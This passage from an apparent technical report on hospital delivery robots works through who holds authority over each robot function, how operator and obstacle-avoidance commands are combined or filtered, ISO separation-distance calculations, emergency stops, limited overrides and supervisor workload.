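The symbols are shorthand, because ability, authority and responsibility have no units of measurement. They mean that people should be held responsible only for what they had the authority to affect, and should have authority only over what they can handle. If a hospital makes the ward manager responsible for keeping a corridor clear during a resuscitation but gives the ward no way to send a robot elsewhere, the manager's responsibility exceeds their authority. If the hospital also gives every nurse a code that releases a halted robot, without telling them about its scanner's blind spots, the nurses' authority exceeds their ability.

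These are design faults because the person on shift usually can't repair them, for example by adding a missing command. An investigation might correctly find that the supervisor had a duty to act and didn't. But if the hospital replaces the supervisor and leaves the desk unchanged, the next person will have the same problem. The hospital can reduce the number of robots or improve the supervisor's view. Otherwise it has to move the duty to an automatic function and hold whoever specified that function responsible for it.

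Designers sometimes break the ordering knowingly. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, the car could take control in an emergency because the driver would react too slowly. The driver could still override the car, despite no longer having the ability to handle the situation, because the law at the time required it. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that, because people have limited capabilities, the human should have final authority over automation in some contexts but not in others, and that the machine should be allowed to initiate a transfer of authority in some cases. Someone has to decide, for each function, whether the person's command is final before engineers work out how the software should resolve conflicting commands.

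### One robot, seven decisions

The table shows one way the hospital could allocate authority over the delivery robot. The last column gives the nearest level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

| Decision | Who or what decides | Who may override | Who must be told | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the destination | Ward staff | Supervisor | Sending and receiving wards, if it changes | 1 |
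| Choosing the route | Planner, within permitted areas | Supervisor for one trip; ward manager by closing a route | Nobody, but the supervisor can look it up | 8 |
| Setting the speed | Controller, up to 1.0 m/s | Supervisor, downwards only | Nobody, but the supervisor can look it up | 8 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Planner and safety layer | Nobody during a trip | Supervisor, if the delay passes 30 seconds | 9 |
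| Opening doors to restricted areas | Robot asks; ward staff approve | Security staff | Supervisor, if staff refuse | 5 |
| Stopping for a person | Safety layer | Nobody while the person is there; the supervisor may release the robot afterwards | Supervisor, every time | 7 |
| Switching off a safety function | Technician and head of logistics together, with the robot out of service | Head of logistics, by switching it back on | Supervisor, ward staff and manufacturer | 1 |

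The same robot operates at levels 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9 in one afternoon. Its average level, about 5.6, would describe a robot that asks for approval or gives notice before it acts, but it does so only at restricted doors. Rating it by its highest level, as the surgical review does, would make it a 9. The levels also change during a trip. When the supervisor takes the joystick, route and speed drop to level 1, while stopping for people should stay at 7.

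Level 9 here is only a notification threshold. The hospital set it at 30 seconds so that the supervisor would not get a message every time someone stepped in front of a robot. A threshold of five minutes would still be level 9, but it would change the supervisor's job considerably.

In the override column, the supervisor can slow the robot down but not speed it up, because slowing it by mistake usually causes a minute's delay, while speeding it up by mistake may break someone's ankle. The supervisor also needs a command to move a stopped robot out of the way at low speed, since it can block a doorway.

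The last row would have revealed the fault behind the accident with the visitor's foot, in which the supervisor unknowingly switched off the slowdown zone. A buyer who asked the manufacturer to fill in such a table would have a fair chance of finding this fault before paying for the robot, if the answers covered joystick mode as well as normal driving.

### The case against one number

The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels and thought they focused attention on the computer rather than on how it works with its operator. The studies also implied that a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a system runs many functions at once, each with its own division of labour, so it can be at several levels at the same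 time.

The task force attributed this to how others had used Sheridan's levels. Sheridan had given people a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given moment, and others had turned the levels into a series of goals for developers to reach in order. Developers who work this way add functions to the machine, and extra staff then fill the gaps between the functions. This hidden staff can be large. According to the report, it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one uncrewed aircraft patrol after demand for patrols outgrew what planners had expected.

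Instead of assigning numbered levels, the board proposed looking at a system from three angles, which takes much more work. The first is the user's position, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander. The second is the phase of the mission. The third is what designers give up when they automate something, such as the ability to cope with surprises. For the hospital, this would mean looking at the robot from the ward, the remote desk and the logistics office during loading, travel and handover, and asking what happens to a finely tuned delivery schedule when builders close a corridor.

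Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, discussed the board's report and added their own objections. They divide autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's capacity to manage without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. The early Mars rovers could do more for themselves than NASA let them, because a failure would have been so expensive, and a large team of engineers managed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. A hospital robot that could use the lift alone but has to wait for a porter is another example. The opposite error, over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its competence warrants, such as letting a hospital robot roam a glazed corridor although its scanner misses glass. A single level cannot distinguish a capable robot that is tightly controlled from an incapable one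 that is given too much freedom. The rule that authority should not exceed ability evidently applies to the robot as well as to its supervisor.

They then list seven faults in the levels. I think the most damaging is that the steps have no consistent order, and a reader buying robots would probably agree.

Autonomy scales give no principled way to decide whether a robot that picks its own route and tells nobody is more autonomous than one that refuses the supervisor's command and reports the refusal. They also treat different kinds of work as interchangeable, encourage people to picture simultaneous activities as a sequence, and offer little help with teamwork or with what a designer should build. The complaint that levels aren't "human-centered" is weaker, since a table of permissions won't make a confusing screen easier to read either.

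Single scales are also a problem for researchers because they mean different things by autonomy. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* notes that most precise definitions in that field grade only how much a human is involved. If people hesitate to deal with an autonomous robot, one researcher may conclude that they dislike losing control, and another that they find its intelligence threatening. The paper proposes six forms of autonomy instead of a single scale.

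These claims rest on expert judgement. The Defense Science Board drew on military programmes, and Bradshaw and colleagues built on its report, so the two sources are not independent. Neither compared projects that used levels with similar projects that didn't, and some of the brittle designs they describe might have been brittle even without levels.

Regulators and buyers have reasonable grounds for wanting a single level. A regulator can't write a separate rule for every row of every robot's table, and a hospital comparing a dozen delivery robots needs some way to shorten the list. SAE's levels give carmakers, insurers and officials a short way to establish whether somebody has to watch the road. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says its own levels should be useful in procurement and standards, but only once each field has defined the task, the thresholds, the compulsory safeguards,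 the test scenarios and the conditions for a downgrade. The level would then be little more than a label for these details.

A buyer can check a claim such as "Level 4 for travel in mapped corridors at up to 1.0 m/s, on SAE's definition of fallback", but learns very little from "Level 4" alone. A hospital could use the level to rule out unsuitable robots and the authority table to choose among the rest.

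### Who gets which powers?

The authority table names roles, but the robot's software deals with user accounts. Role-based access control connects the two: the hospital attaches powers to a role, and people have those powers only while they hold the role. The usual principle is least privilege, which gives each role no more than its work requires. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* extends this to software services, learned models and the robots themselves. For the delivery robot, the roles might look like this:

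| Role | Powers | Who may change them |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone nearby | Press the stop button | Nobody |
| Ward staff | Request deliveries, unlock the drawer, approve doors | Ward manager |
| Ward manager | Close routes on the ward, set quiet hours | Head of logistics |
| Supervisor | Redirect, slow, stop, release or drive a robot | Head of logistics, after training |
| Technician | Run diagnostics, recalibrate sensors, propose switching off a safety function | Head of logistics |
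| Head of logistics | Set speed limits and permitted areas, assign roles | Hospital safety committee |
| Manufacturer | Supply software and propose new stop zones | Safety committee, through the contract |

The stop button needs no login, so a visitor without an account can use it if the robot traps their foot. Releasing the robot does require a login. The rules in the right-hand column also prevent people from expanding their own authority. For example, the head of logistics can appoint a technician but can't also take on that role, because one person could then switch off a scanner without anyone else's agreement.

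This arrangement is harder to follow at night, when the supervisor may be the only person with technical training and the head of logistics may be asleep. If the rules leave no legitimate way to deal with a broken robot, staff will share passwords, and the hospital will no longer know who did what. Hospitals already face a similar problem with patient records. In an emergency, a doctor can often open a normally restricted file by giving a reason, which someone reviews later. The same method could let a supervisor move a robot out of a fire exit at walking pace. It would be unsuitable for letting one person disable obstacle detection for the rest of the night, since the robot could stay parked instead.

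Some powers should depend on the robot's condition as well as the person's role. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that software check permissions, supervision and the robot's health before and during a task. The software should then allow, restrict or refuse the task, or refer it to someone. After a fault, the robot should resume only when someone has resolved the cause and renewed its authority to move. The system could therefore prevent a supervisor from releasing a halted robot until the screen shows a live view of the floor around it.

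The same survey lists new users and new authority policies, along with new sensors and firmware, among the changes that call for a safety review. Hospitals could easily overlook the need to review a permission change, because making one takes a few clicks. Suppose a hospital lets ward nurses release halted robots to reduce the remote supervisors' workload. The robot's code stays the same, and a nurse beside the machine may well have a better view than a supervisor, but the hospital now has to teach perhaps two hundred nurses, rather than a handful of supervisors, where the scanner's blind spots are.

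## When the operator and obstacle avoidance disagree, which prevails?

A supervisor with full permission to drive a delivery robot may steer it towards something the software would avoid. The robot then has two incompatible commands and must send a single command to the motors within a few milliseconds. Engineers can resolve the conflict by switching control between the operator and the software, averaging their commands, letting both apply force to the same joystick, or passing the operator's command through a filter that changes it only when it is unsafe.

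To prevent collisions, obstacle avoidance should normally prevail over the operator, because it reacts faster than a person and works even when the operator is looking at another robot. But a robot can detect an obstacle that isn't there, or stop with its weight against someone's leg, so someone needs a limited way to overrule obstacle avoidance in those cases.

### Taking turns

In traded control, the human and the machine take turns having full control, so the design needs a rule for when control switches. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) used such a rule for steering in a driving simulator. If the driver turned the wheel with a torque above 0.2 newton metres, roughly what a small apple would exert hanging from the rim, the automation's share of the steering fell to zero. The automation began to regain control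 gradually only after the torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second.

Both numbers are compromises. With a lower threshold, a driver could take over by accident, and with a higher one they would have to force the wheel. The delay stops control from switching back and forth while the driver makes small corrections. But on the delivery robot, a one-second delay means a metre of travel with nobody steering after the supervisor lets go of the joystick, unless letting go also applies the brakes.

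Under traded control, whoever took over last prevails completely, even if they are wrong. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) describes a driver who looks up from a phone, mistakenly decides that the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. Traded control gives the driver full control just when they have misjudged the situation. The example is hypothetical, but a supervisor who turns back to one robot after watching seven others is in a similar position.

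The joystick mode that led to the accident with the visitor's foot disabled too much, because it turned off the robot's slowdown zone when it gave the operator control of the steering. A robot's automatic protection can stay on while the operator steers.

### Averaging the commands

Linear blending combines the two commands in fixed proportions:

u = a·u_human + (1 − a)·u_robot

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, and a is the operator's weight, between 0 and 1. Switching is the special case in which a is always 0 or 1, as *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) set a to 0.5, giving the joypad and the obstacle-avoidance software equal weight. Blending is simple and smooth, and it can help over a slow connection because the software keeps correcting the robot's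 heading while the operator's input lags.

A well-known flaw of taking a weighted average of the operator's and planner's commands is that the robot can hit an obstacle that either command alone would avoid. Suppose the robot is driving at 1.0 m/s towards a pillar 2 metres ahead, and its centre has to pass at least 0.6 metres to one side of the pillar's centre. The operator steers left at a sideways speed of 0.4 m/s and the planner steers right at the same speed. Either command alone would clear the pillar by moving the robot 0.8 metres sideways in the two seconds available. With equal weights, the sideways speeds cancel out and the robot drives straight into the pillar.

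Changing the weight prevents a collision only if it gives one side nearly all the control, which is close to switching. The robot moves sideways by 0.8 × (2a − 1) metres, so it misses the pillar only if the weight a is at least 0.875 or at most 0.125.

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) found the same failure by automatically searching for situations in which a robot arm would go wrong. Some collisions occurred even when the simulated human was almost perfect. The human's input and the robot's would each have avoided the obstacle, but they pointed to opposite sides of it.

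Designers can also vary the weight during a task. In *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018), the software gained influence as the robot neared its goal. Operators reported feeling in control but were frustrated when they tried to reach the goal, probably because they were losing influence at that point. A supervisor trying to line the robot up with the laboratory hatch might feel a similar frustration.

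Another remedy is a collision guard, which ignores unsafe operator input. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* shows a car that is dangerous without such a guard and proceeds safely with one. But when the car has to merge into heavy traffic, the guard leaves it frozen, because the software can't find a route it rates as safe enough and so overrules the driver indefinitely.

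*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) still blends the two commands but applies a hard safety limit to the result. Checking each command before blending would not have stopped the robot from hitting the pillar, because both commands would have passed.

### Feeling the disagreement

Haptic shared control also combines human and machine input, but does so through the physical control. In the haptic mode that George and colleagues tested, the driver and the automation applied torque to the same steering wheel at the same time. Unlike in traded control, the automation did not withdraw when the driver pushed back.

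If the supervisor of the delivery robot has a motorised joystick, the stronger push prevails. When the software pushes the stick right with a torque of 0.5 newton metres and the supervisor pushes it left with 0.8, it moves left with the remaining 0.3. Designers can make sure that the supervisor can always prevail by capping the software's torque at a level that anyone can overcome.

A haptic stick makes the conflict more noticeable to the supervisor than blending does. With blending, a supervisor who pushes left and sees the robot go straight may not know whether the cause is the software, a stuck wheel or a slow link. With a haptic stick, the supervisor feels resistance and may realise that the scanner has picked up a drip stand outside the camera's view. If the supervisor and the obstacle avoidance push the stick equally hard in opposite directions, it would still stay in the middle and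 send the robot at the pillar, but the supervisor would have a chance to give way.

The operator can't tell from resistance in the stick what the software has detected, and feels it late over a remote connection. If the round trip takes half a second, a robot at full speed has moved half a metre by the time the supervisor feels the response to a push. Resistance also works only when someone is holding the stick, so it can't protect the seven robots that nobody is driving.

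### Filtering the command

A safety filter passes on a safe command unchanged and alters an unsafe one as little as possible. The command can come from a joystick, a planner or a learned model. Engineers commonly build such filters with a control barrier function, which *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains in detail. The function's value, h, is positive while the robot is inside its safety limits, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it.

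For a robot driving straight at a fixed obstacle, h can be the distance to the obstacle, d, minus the smallest distance allowed, d_min. The filter then enforces this condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −g·h

The safety margin may shrink, but no faster than g times what is left of it. Since a robot moving at speed v uses up the margin at that same speed, the condition becomes a speed limit:

v ≤ g·(d − d_min)

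Let g be 1 per second and d_min be 0.5 metres. If the robot is 1.1 metres from a parked bed, the speed limit is 1 × (1.1 − 0.5) = 0.6 m/s. The filter therefore cuts an operator's command of 1.0 m/s to 0.6 m/s but leaves a command of 0.4 m/s unchanged.

| Distance to the bed | Speed limit | What a 1.0 m/s command becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
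| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

The limit falls continuously, so the robot slows more and more gently and in theory never quite reaches half a metre. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that a larger gain g lets a robot approach more aggressively, while a smaller one makes it brake sooner. With g = 2, the delivery robot could keep its full speed until it was 1.0 metre from the bed, but it would then have to brake at 2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². If the wheels slip on a freshly mopped floor, the software can't enforce the limit.

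A safety filter can change steering as well as speed by searching for the safe command closest to the original. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026), researchers commanded a mobile robot to drive straight ahead at 0.75 m/s regardless of what was in front of it. In a library, the filter slowed the robot to wait for a person crossing and steered it away from a fixed obstacle. In a lobby, it turned the robot away from a wall and stopped it for someone walking past.

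Filters have also corrected people's commands directly. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a user remotely controlled a robot to move paper cups across a table with an obstacle in the way. The user steered the robot's hand towards the obstacle four times, and each time the filter changed the movement and the hand avoided the obstacle. Four attempts by one user are thin evidence of reliability, but they show that a filter can override a person's unsafe commands on real hardware.

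The smallest change to a command isn't always the easiest for bystanders to understand. Parma and colleagues compared a simple filter on a robot arm with a controller that mostly slowed the arm along its planned path and limited how far it could deviate. The second method reduced the average path error by 63 per cent. In a hospital corridor, a robot that slows down is probably easier to predict than one that swerves.

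### When the obstacle is a person walking

The speed limit in the table holds only if the bed stays where it is. Suppose that a person 1.1 metres away walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The gap now closes at the robot's speed plus the person's, so the condition becomes:

v + 1.6 ≤ 1 × (1.1 − 0.5)

v ≤ −1.0 m/s

A negative speed means driving backwards. Stopping is no longer enough, because the margin would still shrink at 1.6 m/s and the rule allows only 0.6 m/s. To satisfy the rule, the robot would have to reverse at full speed, and it could hit someone else.

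Starting earlier doesn't restore the guarantee. At 2.1 metres, a stationary robot just meets the condition, but fails it an instant later if the person keeps walking. After one second the person is at the half-metre boundary. No robot can guarantee its distance from someone who is determined to walk into it and can move faster than it does. The guarantee therefore depends on assuming how other people will move, for example that they will stop or step aside.

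*Can I join you?* (2026) describes a group of robots that reposition themselves around one driven by a person. At each update, a safety filter treats the driven robot as if it would stay where it was last seen. The paper calls the filter a safety intervention and states that it does not guarantee collisions will be avoided, because the motors can deliver only limited acceleration.

If no safe command exists, Parma and colleagues' controller brakes as hard as it can. That seems a reasonable fallback for a delivery robot on wheels. The designers can then promise, more modestly, that the robot will be stationary before anyone reaches it. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* uses this kind of rule for a robot arm, assuming that nobody moves faster than 2 m/s. People can still walk into a stationary robot, but they have a better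 chance of avoiding it, and it doesn't add its own speed to the impact.

### Filters for robots that run on large learned models

Vision-language-action models are large learned models that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. They can attempt many tasks that nobody programmed individually, but they don't guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes several recent attempts to add barrier-function filters to them. The filter acts on the model's output, so engineers usually don't need to change the model.

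Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built a filter that covers a robot arm's whole body and anything it is holding. They ran it on a real arm while people interfered, and on a set of simulated tasks. In simulation, it raised a leading model's collision-avoidance rate from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent, and the robot completed more of its tasks. The filtered robot still failed to avoid a collision in nearly one case in eleven, which would be far too often near patients.

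Filtering may also make the model's next proposal worse, because these models learn from demonstrations and each intervention can take the robot into a situation the demonstrations didn't cover. A worse proposal may then prompt another intervention. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes collecting more varied demonstrations so that the model can carry on from wherever the filter has put the robot. An operator can recognise that the filter has intervened and try something else, but a model without suitable training might keep proposing the same blocked movement.

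Most of these filters deal with geometry. A filter that keeps a robot's arm off a patient may not stop the robot from delivering the wrong drug, because that movement doesn't bring the robot too close to anything. Some researchers add limits based on what objects are, but these depend on recognising the objects correctly.

Learned software can also be slow at times. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that safety calculations must use the worst-case computing time. Suppose a program on the delivery robot usually detects people in 50 milliseconds but occasionally needs 300. In the extra quarter of a second, the robot and an approaching person get another 65 centimetres closer.

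### How far away must the robot stop?

Industrial robots have had a standard answer to this question for years. ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for them. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared its 2011 and 2025 editions and found that a formula for the distance between people and robots, previously in a separate technical specification, is now a binding part of the standard. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the version from that specification:

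S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the protective separation distance. If a person comes closer than this, the robot has to stop or slow down enough to reduce the distance it needs. The table applies the formula to the delivery robot, assuming that people walk at 1.6 m/s and that the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s².

| Term | What it allows for | At 1.0 m/s | At 0.5 m/s |
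|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.12 m | 0.72 m |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's braking distance | 0.25 m | 0.06 m |
| C | How far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in locating the person and the robot | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| S_p | Total | 1.87 m | 1.18 m |

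The person's movement accounts for more than half of both totals, so the walking speed engineers assume matters more than the quality of the brakes. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives 1.6 m/s for walking in a related machinery standard, and 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. The delivery robot would need 1.31 metres at 0.8 m/s, 2.15 metres at 2.0 m/s, and 2.85 metres for a child running at 3 m/s.

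The formula is a useful benchmark for the hospital, but the standard doesn't apply there. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) excludes healthcare, service robots that the public can approach, and the hazards of a robot's mobile base. ISO 13482, a separate standard for service robots, is closer to the hospital's case, but it excludes robots that count as medical devices and some driverless trucks. The draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), warns that anyone who borrows the machinery figures should consider whether they suit elderly people and children. In June 2026, the ISO revision was still a final draft awaiting approval.

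Strict separation would also make the robot nearly useless in a narrow corridor, because at full speed it would have to stop for almost everyone it met. The usual solution is to slow it gradually. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes an outer warning field, in which speed falls in proportion to distance, and an inner protective field, in which the robot stops. If the delivery robot's fields ended at 1.9 and 0.9 metres, it could travel at half speed when someone was 1.4 metres away and pass at 0.25 m/s when they were 1.15 metres away. Both speeds satisfy the formula under the assumptions in the table.

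The cost of stopping varies widely. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a stop zone that grew and shrank with the robot's speed added 11 per cent to production time. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of a robot arm moving objects near a person. A standard module that could only slow or halt the arm completed 41 laps, compared with 994 for their simple filter, which could also move the arm aside. (That filter was the one with the larger path errors.)

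### Stops, restarts and held buttons

A protective stop is automatic, whereas a person triggers an emergency stop. After a protective stop, the robot may be able to resume by itself once the way is clear. After an emergency stop, it should stay still until someone has checked the area and deliberately reset it, because the person who pressed the button may have seen something that the sensors did not detect.

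Automatic restarts are risky because a robot's sensors can miss people. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a system built at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that paused a robot when someone came too close and restarted it when they moved away. The robot's existing safety arrangements had required someone to press a button to restart it. The researchers found that one person could hide another from the laser scanners, so the system could register an area as clear while someone was still in it. Their tracker also ignored places where it had recorded fixed objects. If someone moved an object without updating the record, a person could walk undetected through the space where it had been. A hospital that recorded its parked beds as fixed objects would have the same problem whenever a porter moved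 a bed without updating the record.

When one person supervises eight robots, an emergency stop button could stop one of them or all eight. Stopping all eight is quicker because the supervisor doesn't have to find the right one, but it may leave robots standing in lifts and doorways. A fair compromise would be a large button for the robot shown on the main screen and a separate one for the whole fleet. The button on the robot itself should stop only that robot.

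Hold-to-run controls work the other way round, because the robot moves only while someone keeps pressing. Industrial robots often use a three-position switch, which permits movement in the middle position and stops the robot if the operator lets go or squeezes hard. People may do either when frightened. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard requires such a device when someone tests a robot's program in the special high-speed mode. The standard's ordinary reduced-speed limit is 250 millimetres per second.

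A supervisor could hold a similar button at a remote desk, but the hold then has to reach the robot by radio.

### When the radio link fails

A robot can detect a lost connection by checking for a short message that the desk sends several times a second. If none arrives within a set time, the robot treats the link as failed. With a time limit of half a second, the delivery robot would travel 50 centimetres at full speed before it detected the loss and another 25 while it braked. A shorter limit reduces that distance but causes needless stops whenever the robot moves between wireless access points.

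The right response to a lost link depends on who was driving. If the supervisor was steering with the joystick, the robot should stop, because the corridor has changed since the last command. When the link returns, it should discard any delayed commands and wait for the supervisor to take hold of the stick again. A robot that was driving itself has its route, sensors and safety layer on board, so it can continue for a while, for example to finish crossing a junction and park in the next marked bay.

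The supervisor can't stop a robot that has lost its connection, however well it drives, so the hospital should limit how far it may go while disconnected. Stopping immediately could be worse than continuing if the connection drops as the robot enters a lift. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that the robot switch to whatever state carries the least risk for the task.

The 2025 industrial standard covers some of this for industrial robots. According to Hartmann and colleagues, wireless handheld controls must detect a lost signal and identify which robot they are controlling, and local control takes priority over remote control. Both rules would suit the hospital. A supervisor with eight robots could easily drive the wrong one, and a nurse standing beside a robot should be able to hold it still even if a remote operator commands it to move.

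### Should anyone be able to overrule the safety layer?

The first argument against an override is that the supervisor reacts more slowly than the onboard system. If the video is 0.3 seconds late and the supervisor needs one second to react, the robot travels 1.3 metres at full speed before the supervisor sends a command. The onboard system reacts within 20 centimetres, whether or not the supervisor is busy. A supervisor who has misjudged the situation, like the startled driver, could also use the override, and each successful use would make the next feel more routine.

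But the safety layer is reliable only for what its sensors measure. A reflection on a polished floor or a strip of hanging tape may look like an obstacle and keep the robot waiting for hours. A rule that works as designed can also keep a robot waiting, as with the frozen car in traffic.

The problem is worse when the robot is blocking a fire exit. During an evacuation, people keep entering its stop zone as they pass, so the protective stop lasts as long as the crowd is there, which is when the robot most needs to move.

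The hardest case is a visitor pinned against a wall. A simple stop zone keeps the robot where it is, pressing on the visitor, because a person is too close. At a measured distance of 10 centimetres, the barrier-function filter would set a limit of 1 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.4 m/s, which would make the robot back away. That could free the visitor, or it could drag a leg caught under the frame or hit someone behind, and neither rule takes account of how the person is trapped.

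Industrial practice sometimes allows safety functions to be overridden or suspended. The 2025 standard has separate clauses on overriding protective devices and on muting, which is the temporary, automatic suspension of a protective function. It also covers how people can move a robot without drive power. The draft for service robots has a clause on moving a robot in an emergency.

Moving the robot by hand is the best way to free the pinned visitor. If a nurse can release the brakes with a lever and push the robot away, the nurse can see and feel what is happening, and the motors can't make it worse. Under the hospital robot's authority table, nobody can override a stop while a person is in the way, and a brake release avoids the need for a remote-driving exception to that rule. The release has to work on a slope, though, and the robot has to be light enough for one person to push.

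### Overrides with limits

For false detections and blocked exits, designers can reduce the harm from a mistaken override, most usefully by limiting the robot's speed. At 0.25 m/s the delivery robot has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 1.0 m/s, and under the earlier assumptions it can stop within about 7 centimetres. Low speed offers less protection against crushing, because the motors can keep pushing after contact, so an override also needs a cap on driving force. For the same reason, the industrial standard distinguishes a brief impact, from which the body can recoil, from clamping, where it can't.

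Having to hold down a button keeps someone with the task, although they may still not look at the screen. A time limit prevents an override from becoming the normal setting. In ten seconds at 0.25 m/s, the robot moves 2.5 metres, enough to clear most doorways. The full safety functions then return.

A second person's approval helps most when that person can see something the first can't. If the supervisor asks to drive past a supposed obstacle and a nurse beside the robot confirms that the floor is clear, the hospital has two independent views. Approval from another remote supervisor watching the same camera feed adds much less. At three in the morning, a second person may take several minutes to arrive, which is acceptable for a false detection but not in a fire.

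Another design exempts a single object. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a remotely controlled robot had to touch electrical equipment that its filter would normally make it avoid. The operator selected the target, and the filter ignored it but still applied to everything else. Wilkinson and colleagues' system similarly removes from its obstacle map the object that the arm has to pick up. The delivery robot could use this kind of exemption to push through a swing door. The hospital should not allow it for anything that might be a person, since a supervisor could easily select a blanket without realising somebody was under it.

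For the hospital, these limits could combine as follows:

| Situation | Who may overrule the stop | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent false detection | Supervisor, after someone nearby confirms that the floor is clear | 0.25 m/s, capped force, held button, 10 seconds |
| Blocked fire exit | Anyone nearby, by hand; otherwise the supervisor | By hand at any time; remotely only with a live view of the floor, a held button and nobody in the robot's path |
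| Person pinned | Anyone nearby, by hand | Brakes released, motors off |
| Swing door in the way | Supervisor | Exemption for that door only |

European machinery law, which requires safety functions to keep working under remote orders, favours narrow exceptions like these over a general off switch.

Frequent use of an override should lead to a fix. If supervisors use it to drive past the same patch of shiny floor twenty times a week, the technician can move the scanner, or the hospital can change the floor finish or close the route. The technician needs a log of both the supervisor's original command and the command that reached the motors to find the pattern.

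## Can a supervising person intervene in time?

A remote supervisor can rarely prevent a delivery robot from colliding with someone who steps out in front of it, but can often help a robot that has already stopped, as long as the robot can wait safely for an answer.

Suppose the hospital robot is travelling at 1.0 m/s when a patient steps out of a side room 1.1 metres ahead, and the supervisor is watching the right screen. With the same 0.3 seconds of link delay and one second of reaction time as in the override example, the robot would travel 1.3 metres before starting to brake, so it hits the patient at full speed 0.2 seconds before the command arrives.

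| | Onboard protective stop | Remote supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before braking | 0.2 s | 1.3 s |
| Distance before braking | 0.20 m | 1.30 m |
| Braking distance at 2 m/s² | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Total | 0.45 m | 1.55 m |

If the patient stands still, the onboard system stops the robot with 65 centimetres to spare. A faster network wouldn't help the supervisor much, because even with no network delay the robot would travel 1.25 metres before stopping. Slowing the robot to about 0.43 m/s or less would let the supervisor stop it half a metre short of the patient, but the trip to the laboratory would take at least seven minutes instead of three.

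A one-second reaction time is also optimistic, since it assumes that the supervisor was already looking at this robot. If the supervisor checks eight camera feeds in turn for five seconds each, each robot goes unwatched for 35 seconds out of every 40. At full speed, a robot travels 35 metres in that time.

### How long does a stopped robot wait?

When a robot has stopped at a blocked corridor, the supervisor has time to think but may be busy with another robot. Suppose each robot needs 30 seconds of help every ten minutes. Eight robots then need four minutes of help in every ten, so the supervisor is busy 40 per cent of the time. If the calls come at random, roughly two in five arrive while the supervisor is helping another robot.

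Queueing theory gives the average wait. If every call takes the same time S, and the supervisor is busy for a fraction b of the time, then:

average wait = b × S ÷ (2 × (1 − b))

For eight robots, the average wait is 0.4 × 30 ÷ 1.2 = 10 seconds. This includes calls the supervisor answers at once, so robots that have to wait do so for about 25 seconds on average.

| Robots per supervisor | Time spent helping | Average wait |
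|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 4 s |
| 8 | 40% | 10 s |
| 12 | 60% | 23 s |
| 16 | 80% | 60 s |

Doubling the fleet from eight to sixteen makes the average wait six times as long. At twenty robots, the calls would take up all of the supervisor's time. (The formula overstates the longer waits somewhat, because a robot that is already waiting doesn't make new calls.)

Real calls would also come in clusters. If a lift breaks down and strands four robots at once, the last one waits a minute and a half. The 30 seconds also has to include working out which robot is calling, where it is and what it was doing. If that adds ten seconds to each call, the supervisor is busy 53 per cent of the time instead of 40, and the average wait more than doubles to 23 seconds.

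A delay of 23 seconds does no harm to a linen delivery, but it could matter a great deal if the robot is blocking the door of a resuscitation room. The desk should therefore show urgent calls first, and for that the software has to report when the robot is in a doorway.

### What watching does to people

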